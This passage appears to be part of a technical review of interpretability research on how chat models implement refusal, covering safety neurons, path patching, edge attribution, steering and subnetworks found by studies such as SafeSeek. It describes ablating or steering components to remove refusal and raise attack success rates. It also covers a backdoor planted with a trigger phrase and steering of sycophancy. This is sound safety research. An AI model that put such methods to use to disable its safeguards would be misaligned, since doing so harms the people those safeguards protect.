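The team also repeated the search after training models to be helpful instead of harmless. Of the roughly 20,000 neurons that the team counts as safety neurons, about 15,000 also appeared on the helpfulness list. The lists for reasoning and for extracting information overlapped much less with the safety list.

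Chen and colleagues tested what the shared neurons do by copying the neurons' activations between models. When a safety-trained Llama received activations from a helpfulness-trained one, its helpfulness score rose by 9.3, but its harm score rose by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions. The shared neurons can therefore make answers safer or less safe, depending on their activations, so "makes the model refuse" would be a poor description of their role. Chen and colleagues think this explains why training for one quality often reduces the other.

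### Components with several uses

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many features.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on harmful requests and recipes, and 0 on everything else. If we replace its activation on a request to make a bomb with its activation on a request to make a pie, nothing changes, and the neuron seems to carry no information about harm. If we use a request for a poem instead, the activation falls to 0, and the neuron looks like a harm detector. A correct description of its role would have to list everything that activates it, and researchers could never be sure the list was complete.

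Attention heads can have the same problem. If a head moves several kinds of information, ablating it removes all of them, and an interchange test swaps every kind that differs between the two prompts.

One remedy is to look for combinations of neurons. Geiger and colleagues note that the individual weights of a network trained on the shapes task give no clue about whether it follows the algorithm. A method that learns how to rotate the network's hidden vector into new coordinates can still find the algorithm's steps, but someone has to propose the algorithm first.

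### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units in the weights themselves, without a hypothesis about any particular behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix W of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces:

W x ≈ Σ (v · x) u

Each piece has its own vectors, v and u. It measures how much of the direction v is present in the input x and writes u in proportion. The vectors therefore specify what the piece reads and writes, which are two parts of a role claim. Researchers still have to work out what those directions mean and when the piece matters.

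The method searches for pieces such that only a few matter for any one input and the rest can be removed in any combination with little effect on the output. During training, another process searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most, which makes it harder for the method to produce pieces that the original model doesn't use.

The team applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 mattered for each token on average. Many pieces had narrow roles. In one attention layer, for example, a piece of the key matrix responded to the word "it", and a piece of the query matrix responded to certain forms of the verb "to be". Together they helped the model detect phrases such as "it is".

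These pieces usually spanned several heads. One head looked like a standard previous-token head, but a single pair of pieces produced the preference for recent tokens in that head and in several others. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed this preference in all of them. If refusal works similarly, a safety head may do only part of a computation shared across several heads. Ablating the head would then remove that part along with parts of unrelated computations.

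Bushnaq and colleagues also used a piece's apparent role to predict the effect of an edit. They changed the output vector of a piece involved in emoticons to make the model favour the letter "o" as the next character, and the edit worked as predicted. The team says it deliberately chose an easy case. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects.

These results can't yet describe a safety neuron, because the model is small and has no safety training. The decomposition is also incomplete. With only the pieces that the method marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its original training. A longer search also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changed the output drastically. A decomposition of a chat model would have to do better in both respects before anyone could rely on it to identify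 which pieces refusal uses.

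## How can one show that the components are connected?

A researcher who knows what a safety head computes still has to find out which later components use the result. Neither a list of heads nor the layout of a transformer shows this. Every component reads from the shared residual stream, so in principle each one can affect every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note that most of these possible connections hardly matter for any given task.

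Five safety heads, each in a different layer, make ten pairs of an earlier and a later head. Each pair may or may not be connected, so there are 1,024 possible wiring diagrams. The heads might form a chain in which each one depends on the one before it. Or they might have no effect on one another, and their outputs might add up to a signal just strong enough for the model to refuse. In either case, removing any one head could stop refusal.

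### Path patching

To test a single edge, a researcher can change an earlier component's contribution to the residual stream in the input to one later component, and leave it unchanged for all the others. Wang and colleagues introduced this technique, path patching, to trace the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

A test of refusal would need two matched prompts, such as a request about making a bomb and one about making a pie. It would also need a sender (say, an early head that may detect harm) and a receiver (a later head that may promote refusal). The test has four steps:

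1. Run the model on both requests and store what every head writes.
2. Run it on the bomb request again, giving the sender its value from the pie request and holding the other heads at their stored values. Record what the receiver computes from this input.
3. Run it on the bomb request once more, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it running normally.
4. Compare the refusal score with the score from the normal run.

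If the score falls, the receiver uses something that the sender supplies. Step 2 distinguishes this method from ordinary patching. Suppose the sender affects the receiver only through a third head between them. Ordinary patching would still change the receiver, because the third head would pass the change on. Path patching holds the third head at its stored value, so the receiver stays the same and the researcher learns that the two heads have no direct edge.

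An edge that Wang and colleagues call "direct" can run through an MLP block, because they held the heads fixed but let the MLP blocks respond. That was reasonable in a study of heads, but it could hide a lot in a study of refusal, because MLP blocks may write much of the refusal signal.

The receiver can also be part of a head, such as its queries or keys. Wang and colleagues tested these separately for the induction heads. They found that previous token heads affect the keys, but found no heads with a significant effect on the queries.

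Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, this gives

output = f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

All four x's are normally the same input. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, a researcher changes only x₃. Both layers may matter a great deal even if this change has no effect, so a set of paths can specify whether the layers are connected, which a set of components can't.

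They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. As in Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests, the usual account left a lot out. The paths in that account scored 28.2%, where 100% means reproducing the model's loss on every token. Adding paths through more of the first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6%.

### Connections between groups of components

Two studies have run coarser tests on refusal, using ordinary matched prompts. *From Detection to Refusal* identified "detection heads", which attend more to a harmful word than to the neutral word that replaces it, and "refusal heads", whose output points in a refusal direction. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads. The researchers then swapped the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and neutral prompts. In five of the six models, putting neutral outputs into the harmful run closed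 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the opposite swap closed 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%.

This is better evidence than the removal, since the heads really produce the swapped values. But it only links the detection heads to the refusal heads as groups. It doesn't establish which detection head feeds which refusal head, or whether the influence enters through queries, keys or values.

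Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested whether attention affects refusal by way of later MLP blocks. They gave a range of attention layers their outputs from the matched prompt, which shifted the refusal score. Then they repeated the swap while restoring a chosen set of later MLP blocks to their normal outputs:

share blocked = (score after swap − score after swap and restoration) / (score after swap − normal score)

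Where the swap had a clear effect, restoration blocked 64% of it in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% to 69% in Qwen3-8B and 82% to 87% in Gemma4-12B, with the models' reasoning mode off. In Gemma, the swap raised the number of refused harmless requests from 14 to 58 out of 100, and restoring the MLP blocks brought it back to 16. But in Qwen3.5-9B, restoration blocked only 11% to 19%.

Restoring attention in matching layers stopped much less of the effect than restoring MLP blocks, so the type of component matters. The choice of MLP blocks seems to matter less, since restoring randomly chosen later blocks also stopped 30% to 84% of the effect. In one of the Gemma tests, this worked almost as well as restoring the selected blocks (84.4% against 86.6%). Much of the influence evidently passes through late MLP blocks, but the experiment doesn't identify the particular edges that carry it.

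### Scoring every edge at once

Path patching needs separate runs for each edge, which is impractical when a model has hundreds of thousands of candidates. Edge attribution patching applies to edges the gradient shortcut that Li and Subramani used for components. It estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

score of edge u → v = (u's output on the other prompt − u's output on this one) · (gradient of the loss with respect to v's input)

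An edge scores highly only if a large change in u's output arrives where the model's answer is sensitive to it.

The estimate fails when the refusal score has levelled off. Imagine a model whose refusal score rises one-for-one with a harm signal until the signal reaches 2, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, so replacing the first value with the second would lower the refusal score by 2. At 3, though, a small change in the signal doesn't affect the refusal score, so the gradient and the edge's score are both zero. A model that refuses very confidently may well be on a plateau like this.

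Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. With five blends, the signal in the example would be 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.6. The estimated drop is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

They compared both estimates with actual patching on six simple tasks in GPT-2 small. The scores from integrated gradients correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on every task. On the indirect-object task, though, the graphs built from either estimate levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those built from actual patching soon passed 0.8. The method is therefore best used to shortlist edges. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that, like patching, each version needs a second input that lines up with the first, and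 an edge that behaves identically on both will score zero.

### Top-ranked edges and connected graphs

A researcher with a score for each edge can keep the top few hundred or few thousand, but these may not connect to one another. The list might include an edge from a head to a late MLP block but none of the edges that carry information into the head.

Hanna and colleagues delete any head with no incoming edges, because in their tests such a head receives only altered input and so contributes nothing. On a grammar task, this pruning removed every edge from the sets of 100 and 200 that plain edge attribution chose. In a connected graph, every edge lies on a complete path from a starting point to an end point. One can build such a graph by taking the top-ranked edges, discarding any that are not on a complete path, and adding more from the ranking until enough remain.

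Connection matters most when researchers set the kept edges to their values from the normal run. An edge just before the end point can then carry a result computed by components outside the kept set, and the set will look like a complete mechanism. Not every conclusion depends on connection, though. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) rebuilt its graphs so that they stayed connected, and found that the better of two scoring methods was still better.

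### The edges that rebuild a refusal coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, applied edge attribution with integrated gradients to refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They started from a refusal direction, v, which is the difference between the average residual streams on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, scaled to length one. The refusal coordinate measures how far the residual stream h at a token points in that direction:

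z = v · h

The study splits the model at one middle layer. A "reconstruction circuit" consists of edges before that layer that rebuild the coordinate after a specified disruption, and a "transmission circuit" consists of edges after it that carry a change in the coordinate to the model's answer. Both are circuits only in the loose sense, because the study does not assign roles to the components.

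Two formulas measure how well a graph C does:

F(C) = [m(only C) − m(disrupted)] / [m(normal) − m(disrupted)]

N(C) = [m(normal) − m(C ablated)] / [m(normal) − m(disrupted)]

Here m is the quantity the graph should reproduce. "Only C" means the graph's edges have their normal values and all others have their disrupted ones, and "C ablated" means the reverse. F measures faithfulness and N measures necessity. If m is 10 normally, 0 after the disruption, 9 with only C and 2 with C ablated, then F is 90% and N is 80%. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a graph faithful if F is at least 85%.

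For the reconstruction circuit, m was the refusal coordinate summed over the tokens of a harmful request. The disruption removed the refusal direction from the residual stream throughout the model. A connected graph with 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) reached an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90% on 64 requests that were not used to find it.

These figures are striking for so small a graph, but they measure the coordinate, not refusal itself. They also depend on the disruption, because both runs used the same harmful request and differed only in whether the refusal direction was present. An early head that detects the word "bomb" and records this in some other direction would write much the same thing in both runs, so its edges would score close to zero however much refusal depended on them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore say that the graph shows how the coordinate recovers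 from this disruption, not how the model normally forms it from a harmful request.

### Restoring the coordinate

The behavioural tests used a different set of edges, the 3,000 highest-scoring ones from the same ranking, with no requirement that they connect. The model refused 93.8% of 64 harmful requests normally and 6.3% after the disruption. It refused 95.3% when only the 3,000 edges kept their normal values, and 20.3% when only those edges lost them.

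The researchers also measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. The average was normally 4.943, a probability of about 99%, and ablating the 3,000 edges lowered it to −9.734, or less than 0.01%. Ablating three random graphs of the same size left it between 4.55 and 4.70, so the number of edges can't explain the drop. But a random graph is a weak control, because most edges matter very little.

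Next, they kept the 3,000 edges ablated and restored only the refusal coordinate, one number per token, at the middle layer. The log-odds rose to 4.099, which recovers 94.2% of the loss:

(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 0.942

Restoring the entire residual stream at that layer recovered all of it, as it should, because later layers then receive their usual input.

So nearly all the damage from ablating these edges reaches the start of the answer through one coordinate, which is a substantial finding about how the two halves of the model fit together. It doesn't imply that refusal as a whole depends on a single number, because the researchers selected the edges for their effect on this coordinate and measured the recovery only at the end of the prompt. They don't claim the broader result.

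### The edges that carry steering

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the residual stream while a model runs, to change its behavior. To find the transmission circuit, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu steered the model away from refusal and looked for later edges that carried the effect into the text. They compared the steered and unsteered models on the same partial answers, at the points where the two preferred different next tokens.

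A connected graph with 8,000 of 194,117 candidate edges (4.12%) reached an F of 87.05% and an N of 99.69%. Steering lowered the refusal rate from 98.44% to 3.13%. The rate was 9.38% when the effect could pass only through the graph, but stayed at 98.44% when it could pass only through a random graph. Blocking the 8,000 edges entirely cancelled the effect of steering.

The controls are strong evidence that steering works through these edges, but they don't show whether the model uses them without steering. Steering adds a signal to the middle of the network at a strength the researchers choose, and later components may respond to it along routes that carry little signal during an ordinary refusal. The study therefore doesn't identify the graph as the circuit that normally produces refusal.

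The researchers also joined the 699 edges to a separate set of 10,000 later edges and compared the result with graphs found in a single step from input to output. The joined graph had an F of 85.61%, against 71.10% for the same number of top-ranked edges. A connected graph found in one step needed 21,605 edges to do about as well, so splitting the search at the refusal direction gave a more compact description. However, the whole residual stream passed from the first half to the second, so the comparison doesn't test whether the coordinate alone is enough.

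### Sycophancy as a contrast

The same study examined sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It used one direction taken from the model's state at the end of the prompt and another from its state while answering. The table gives the graphs for both traits.

| What the graph reproduces | Edges | Connected? | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal coordinate | 699 | Yes | 98.8% | 93.9% |
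| Effect of refusal steering | 8,000 | Yes | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy coordinate (prompt) | 3,000 | No | 103.0% | 87.3% |
| Sycophancy coordinate (prompt) | 16,451 | Yes | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy coordinate (answer) | 3,000 | No | 97.9% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy coordinate (answer) | 14,656 | Yes | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Effect of sycophancy steering (answer) | 2,998 | Yes | 91.6% | 99.7% |

Steering sycophancy takes fewer edges than steering refusal. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering lowered the model's average sycophancy from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering through only the 2,998 edges lowered it to 39.4. From these scores alone, someone might conclude that the edges form a compact sycophancy circuit.

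Rebuilding the coordinates was much harder. The unconnected sets of 3,000 edges have excellent scores, but they include edges right next to the coordinate and form no complete path from the input. With complete paths required, the prompt coordinate needed more than five times as many edges, and no graph tried for the answer coordinate reached 85%.

They then looked at sycophancy that arises without steering, by comparing instructions to be sycophantic with instructions not to be. Replacing only the answer coordinate with its value under the opposite instruction removed 29.73% of the shift in the model's preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.51%. Most of the instruction's effect must therefore reach the answer by other means, even though steering that coordinate is effective.

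A graph for the natural difference between the two instructions, from input to output, was also very large. With 9,776 edges, it had an N of 101.1% but an F of only 16.9%. Ablating this graph was enough to remove the sycophancy, but the graph couldn't produce it. With 99,979 edges, F was still only 76.8%.

Refusal looks much simpler than sycophancy by these measures, but the study did not run an equivalent test for refusal, one that uses the natural difference between a harmful and a harmless request instead of an artificial disruption. Such a test might also find a broader graph. The results come from one model, and edge attribution returns one high-scoring graph even though others may do equally well.

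### How steering passes through attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced refusal steering in more detail through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered the models towards refusal on harmless requests and away from it on harmful ones. To recover 85% of the effect, they needed about 10% of the later edges in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The remaining edges recovered almost none of it.

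For Gemma and Llama, they also derived steering directions in three different ways. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the graphs that carried them shared about 90% of the smaller graph's edges. A graph found with one direction also worked for the others, whereas a random graph twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. The graph therefore looks like a general property of steering at that layer, but it could still be a property of steering and not of refusal, since all three directions enter the model at the same place and have the same goal.

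Cheng and colleagues then asked whether steering acts mainly on where heads attend or on what they write. They steered the models while blocking one kind of effect at a time:

| What the researchers held fixed or removed | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Where all heads attend | 8.83% |
| The values that heads read | 64.00% |
| Steering's direct effect on MLP blocks | 45.17% |

Steering evidently changes what heads write far more than where they attend. The edge scores are consistent with this, since no more than about 11% of the highest-ranked edges in each graph led into queries or keys.

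An ordinary refusal may well work differently from one produced by steering. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, flattening the attention of a few heads stopped many refusals, which suggests that where those heads attended mattered, though the flattening may also have disrupted the model in other ways. To refuse a request, a model has to find the harmful part of it, and it uses attention to do so. Steering supplies the result directly, so the later heads only have to pass it on. If that is right, even a faithful graph of steering would leave out much of the mechanism that detects harm.

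*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* identifies a subnetwork that is enough for steering, but not the edges between its components. In four models, steering through only 28% to 48% of the components kept 88% to 101% of the full effect. Those components could affect one another in sequence or could all act separately.

### What travels along an edge

A strict circuit must specify what is computed as well as which edges matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that finding the parts that matter "does not consider what computations they perform", and this applies to paths as much as to heads. The ambiguity between harm, alarming words and the chat format also applies to edges. If the three always occur together in the test prompts, an edge will have the same score whichever one it carries information about.

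Wang and colleagues dealt with this by alternating between two kinds of work. Whenever path patching led them to a new group of heads, they ran separate tests of what those heads did before tracing the circuit further back. For the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, they built sentences that changed the position of the names, the names themselves, or both. They then gave the heads their outputs from those sentences and found that the right name's lead was roughly

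2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

The position variable is 1 if the heads signal the original position of the repeated name and −1 if they signal the reverse. The name variable is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The heads therefore send two kinds of information, and position counts for more than twice as much as name. Path patching had already shown that the edge existed, but it couldn't have shown what information the edge carries or how much each kind counts.

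Cheng and colleagues did a more limited analysis of this kind. They took what steering causes each important head to write and projected it onto the vocabulary. For some heads, the top tokens were words such as "forbidden". They did not examine the MLP blocks closely, although about half of the highest-ranked edges lead into them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report no tests of what individual components compute, so the 699 edges show where a refusal signal travels but not what each component does with it.

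## Is a small subnetwork that refuses on its own a circuit?

Researchers can search for a whole set of components instead of relying on single heads or edges, then test the set by removing it and, separately, by switching off everything else. If the model stops refusing in the first test and still refuses in the second, it seems natural to conclude that the set is what produces refusal.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) take this approach. They criticise earlier studies for isolating separate components, and say their method finds "functionally complete" safety circuits. Their results are among the most striking in this field. The sets of components they find are circuits in the loose sense, but the evidence that they are circuits in the strict sense is much weaker.

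### Learning which parts to keep

SafeSeek gives each attention head and neuron a switch that multiplies its output by one or zero. The search adjusts these switches and leaves the model's weights fixed. A combination of switches scores better if the remaining subnetwork behaves as the researchers want, and worse if it keeps many heads or neurons. A "neuron" here can be one output of any weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention heads.

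In the general version of the method, the subnetwork should give each possible next token about the same probability as the full model does. For refusal, Yu and colleagues instead looked for a small subnetwork that refuses harmful requests and a large one that has lost the ability to refuse them. Each had its own switches, and the search penalised overlap between the two.

They tested the results on requests similar to those used in the search and on a separate collection of harmful tasks for AI agents. A safety classifier judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rates (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters.

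| Parts left on | ASR, similar requests | ASR, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| All but 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% |
| Only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The removed units clearly matter for refusal, and removing them did not simply break the model. Its score fell from 69.7% to 64.2% on a broad knowledge test and from 54.7% to 52.9% on a test of everyday situations. Qwen3-8B gave similar results, although the subnetwork that refused on its own was larger, with 0.87% of heads and 9.10% of neurons.

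### The removed set and the kept set

Yu and colleagues use the same name for the set they removed and the set they kept, but these are different sets, with different numbers of heads and neurons. They removed about 31 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads in one test and kept only about three in the other, but the kept set has more neurons. The tests therefore show that one set is necessary and another is sufficient, but not that any single set is both.

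When the team searched for neurons without treating whole heads as units, they found a third set, only 0.32% of neurons, whose removal raised the ASR to 96.1% on similar requests and 96.6% on agent tasks. So the larger set of heads and neurons is neither the only small set whose removal stops refusal nor the smallest. Attention may still matter, because the neurons in the third set could include parts of attention heads.

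A toy model shows how a set can refuse on its own without being responsible for the full model's refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever its total is above zero. Set R writes 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. Set S always writes 1. The rest of the model always writes −2, which pushes the model towards answering.

| Parts left on | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 + 1 − 2 = 2: refuses | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1: answers |
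| All but R | 1 − 2 = −1: answers | 1 − 2 = −1: answers |
| Only S | 1: refuses | 1: refuses |
| All but S | 3 − 2 = 1: refuses | 0 − 2 = −2: answers |

A researcher who removed R and kept S would get the same pattern as in the Llama experiment. But S carries no information about harm, and removing it from the full model would show that the model doesn't need it to refuse harmful requests. S refuses on its own only because the parts that normally push towards answering are off.

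Something similar may have happened in another of the team's experiments. They planted a backdoor in Llama by training it to refuse any prompt that contained a hidden trigger phrase. Removing 0.42% of the units eliminated the planted refusal, and a subnetwork with about 1.7% of the units produced it on its own.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much of this subnetwork remained in the model after the removal. The overlap was 1.70% of all units, which they take as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. But 1.70% is almost the entire subnetwork, so the model that no longer showed the planted refusal still contained nearly every unit sufficient for it, and the necessary and sufficient sets barely overlapped.

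### Does the subnetwork refuse harmless requests too?

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero doesn't show that a subnetwork can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A subnetwork that refused every request or wrote only nonsense would also have an ASR of zero, because it would never give a harmful answer.

The search for Llama's refusal subnetwork could have found one that refuses every request, because its stated goal covers only harmful requests. Yu and colleagues report no test of the isolated subnetwork on harmless ones. Their tests of general ability used the model with the subnetwork removed, so they don't show what the subnetwork does alone.

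The subnetwork's small size gives some reason to suspect that it refuses everything. Only attention can carry information from the request to the position where the reply begins, and the subnetwork has about three heads. Those might be enough to carry information about harm, but a subnetwork that refuses everything wouldn't need to carry any. The isolated Qwen subnetwork had an ASR of 2.3% on similar requests and 7.8% on agent tasks, so it apparently doesn't refuse everything.

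Nonsense is less likely because the search aimed for refusals, but the team did meet this problem elsewhere in the paper. When they left out the step that forces switches to be fully on or off during the search, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0%, but so did the model's score on a mathematics test. They call the low success rate "an artifact of model collapse".

The backdoor experiment included a kind of check that the refusal experiment lacks. The isolated subnetwork gave the planted refusal on every prompt with the trigger and on almost none without it. SafeSeek can therefore find a subnetwork that discriminates between prompts, at least when the search is set up to find one. The equivalent check for ordinary refusal would be to run the isolated subnetwork on harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

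*SafeEvo*, a later paper with the same first author, measured refusals directly. It searched three base models, which had no safety training, for small sets of MLP neurons that were enough for the model to refuse when the other MLP neurons were turned off. All attention heads stayed on.

| Base model | Refusals, whole model | Neurons in the set | Refusals, set alone | Refusals, set removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
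| Llama-3-8B | 48.04% | 0.74% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.15% | 0.80% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 15.63% | 0.75% | 100% | 0% |

These requests weren't in the collection used for the search, so the sets weren't merely fitted to the search examples. On another benchmark, removing the sets raised the attack success rate far more than removing random sets of the same size.

But the isolated subnetworks do not behave like the models they came from. Mistral refuses about one in six harmful requests, and a faithful account of it should explain why it refuses those and answers the rest. A subnetwork that refuses all of them does not preserve that difference. Choosing which neurons to keep is a kind of training, and here it seems to have strengthened a weak tendency to refuse until the subnetwork refused every harmful request.

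The choice of examples probably contributes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found that a circuit discovered on one task was not faithful to a second, but one discovered on an even mixture of the two was faithful to both. Searching for a subnetwork that matches the full model on both harmful and harmless requests would better test whether a small subnetwork can determine when to refuse.

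### What a mask leaves out

Even if the isolated subnetwork answered every harmless request correctly, the mask would show only which units are on, not how they produce the answers. Barez and colleagues say that the circuit framework makes explicit how components causally interact.

*SafeEvo* says that its selected neurons form a computational subgraph, not just a collection of isolated neurons. This claim has some merit, because if a subnetwork can turn a request into a refusal by itself, some route from input to output must run through the parts that remain. If removing a set of parts breaks refusal, that doesn't guarantee that the set contains such a route. But the subnetwork keeps every connection between the remaining parts, and the experiment doesn't show which ones matter or what they carry.

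A circuit can also look better than it is when a test keeps every connection from its components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits with only their selected edges, then with every outgoing edge from the components where those edges start. Keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A set of components can therefore perform very well through connections that nobody identified as part of the mechanism.

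The units may also do something different from what their name suggests. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a "safety circuit" of 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, selected for their effect on whether the model favours refusing or agreeing. Removing these neurons changed the format of the response to 80% of 520 harmful prompts but produced almost no harmful answers, so they controlled which refusal template the model used rather than whether it refused.

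That study found 22 neurons in its set that promote refusal and 28 that suppress agreement. Removing both groups had nearly the same effect as the sum of removing each alone, which suggests that they act largely independently. These findings begin to describe the neurons' roles, and they change what the circuit appears to be for.

### Completeness and minimality

In their study of the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues asked that a circuit be faithful, include everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). Calling a subnetwork "functionally complete" is a different claim from completeness in this sense.

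They illustrate completeness with a model that has two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one works. C₁ performs the task perfectly alone, so it is faithful. But it leaves out half of what the model uses. The way to expose this is to remove the same parts K from the proposed circuit C and from the full model M, then compare their performance F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

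A complete circuit should have a low incompleteness score for every K. Suppose F is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, so its F is 0. The full model still has C₂ after K is removed, so its F is 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the maximum.

Minimality requires that each component v should matter in at least some setting:

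importance of v after removing K = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

If C contains both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still works. But if the researcher removes C₂ first, removing that component makes the model fail, so it belongs in the circuit.

Checking every subset is impractical, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to maximize incompleteness. Only the last method showed that their 26-head circuit was incomplete. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test.

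They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its average lead for the correct name differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it looked better by faithfulness alone. But removing whole classes of heads, or even random sets, showed that it was less complete.

If a set could refuse alone and the model could not refuse without it, that set would pass the completeness test when K is empty and when K is the whole set, but it could still fail for subsets in between. The SafeSeek experiments don't establish even those two cases for Llama, because the set they keep differs from the set they remove. The paper's ablations also don't test whether each kept unit is needed.

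### Consistency and specificity

A set of units can also pass tests of necessity and sufficiency because it contains components the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani therefore looked at consistency (whether the same units matter across examples of a task) and specificity (whether a task depends on its own circuit more than on circuits found for other tasks).

They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. In each of five models, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores for each of 1,000 examples per task. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples.

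To measure specificity, they removed each task's circuit in turn and compared the drops in accuracy:

specificity gap for task A = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without the other tasks' circuits

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only 2 points, so addition depends on the other circuits almost as much as on its own.

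The results differed greatly between whole components and individual neurons. Reuse here means the share of the units selected for a single example that also belong to the task's circuit. One scoring method is edge attribution with integrated gradients. The other is relevance patching, a related method that changes how the importance signal passes back through the layers.

| Units | Median reuse | Specificity gap, integrated gradients | Specificity gap, relevance patching |
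|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

In the reuse column, the first figure comes from integrated gradients and the second from relevance patching.

Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but the neurons that mattered varied greatly from one example to the next. They found the same contrast when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

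The shared components help explain the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent most of its attention to the marker that opens every text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Researchers could easily list heads like these as safety heads.

Even when only the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's were removed, other tasks generally suffered at least as much damage as the task itself. Addition was an exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95% and on the other tasks by 25% on average.

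Removing the set SafeSeek found causes only small losses on general tests, which suggests that the set is fairly specific. This is plausible for a set made up largely of neurons. But those tests don't show whether removing sets found for other tasks would damage refusal just as much. The neuron results also raise doubts about consistency, since a set selected for refusal as a whole may contain different neurons for requests about weapons, fraud or self-harm.

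The study is a limited guide to refusal because its models had at most 4 billion parameters and none of its tasks required a long answer. The two scoring methods also select largely different units for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Agreement between the methods would therefore be stronger evidence than a good score from either one.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

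Even if a circuit passes all these tests, other explanations might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough to check every possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They ran each subnetwork on its own and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found about 536 per subnetwork on average.

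The interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, a network could compute whether at least one input is true and then exclude the case where both are. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer "true" if either holds. Both algorithms give the right answer for every input, so we can't tell from the output which one the network uses.

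Méloux and colleagues also chose an algorithm first, then looked for neurons that might carry out its steps, checking each match with interchange tests. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm. Stating roles and checking them with interchange tests therefore narrows the possibilities but doesn't guarantee a single answer.

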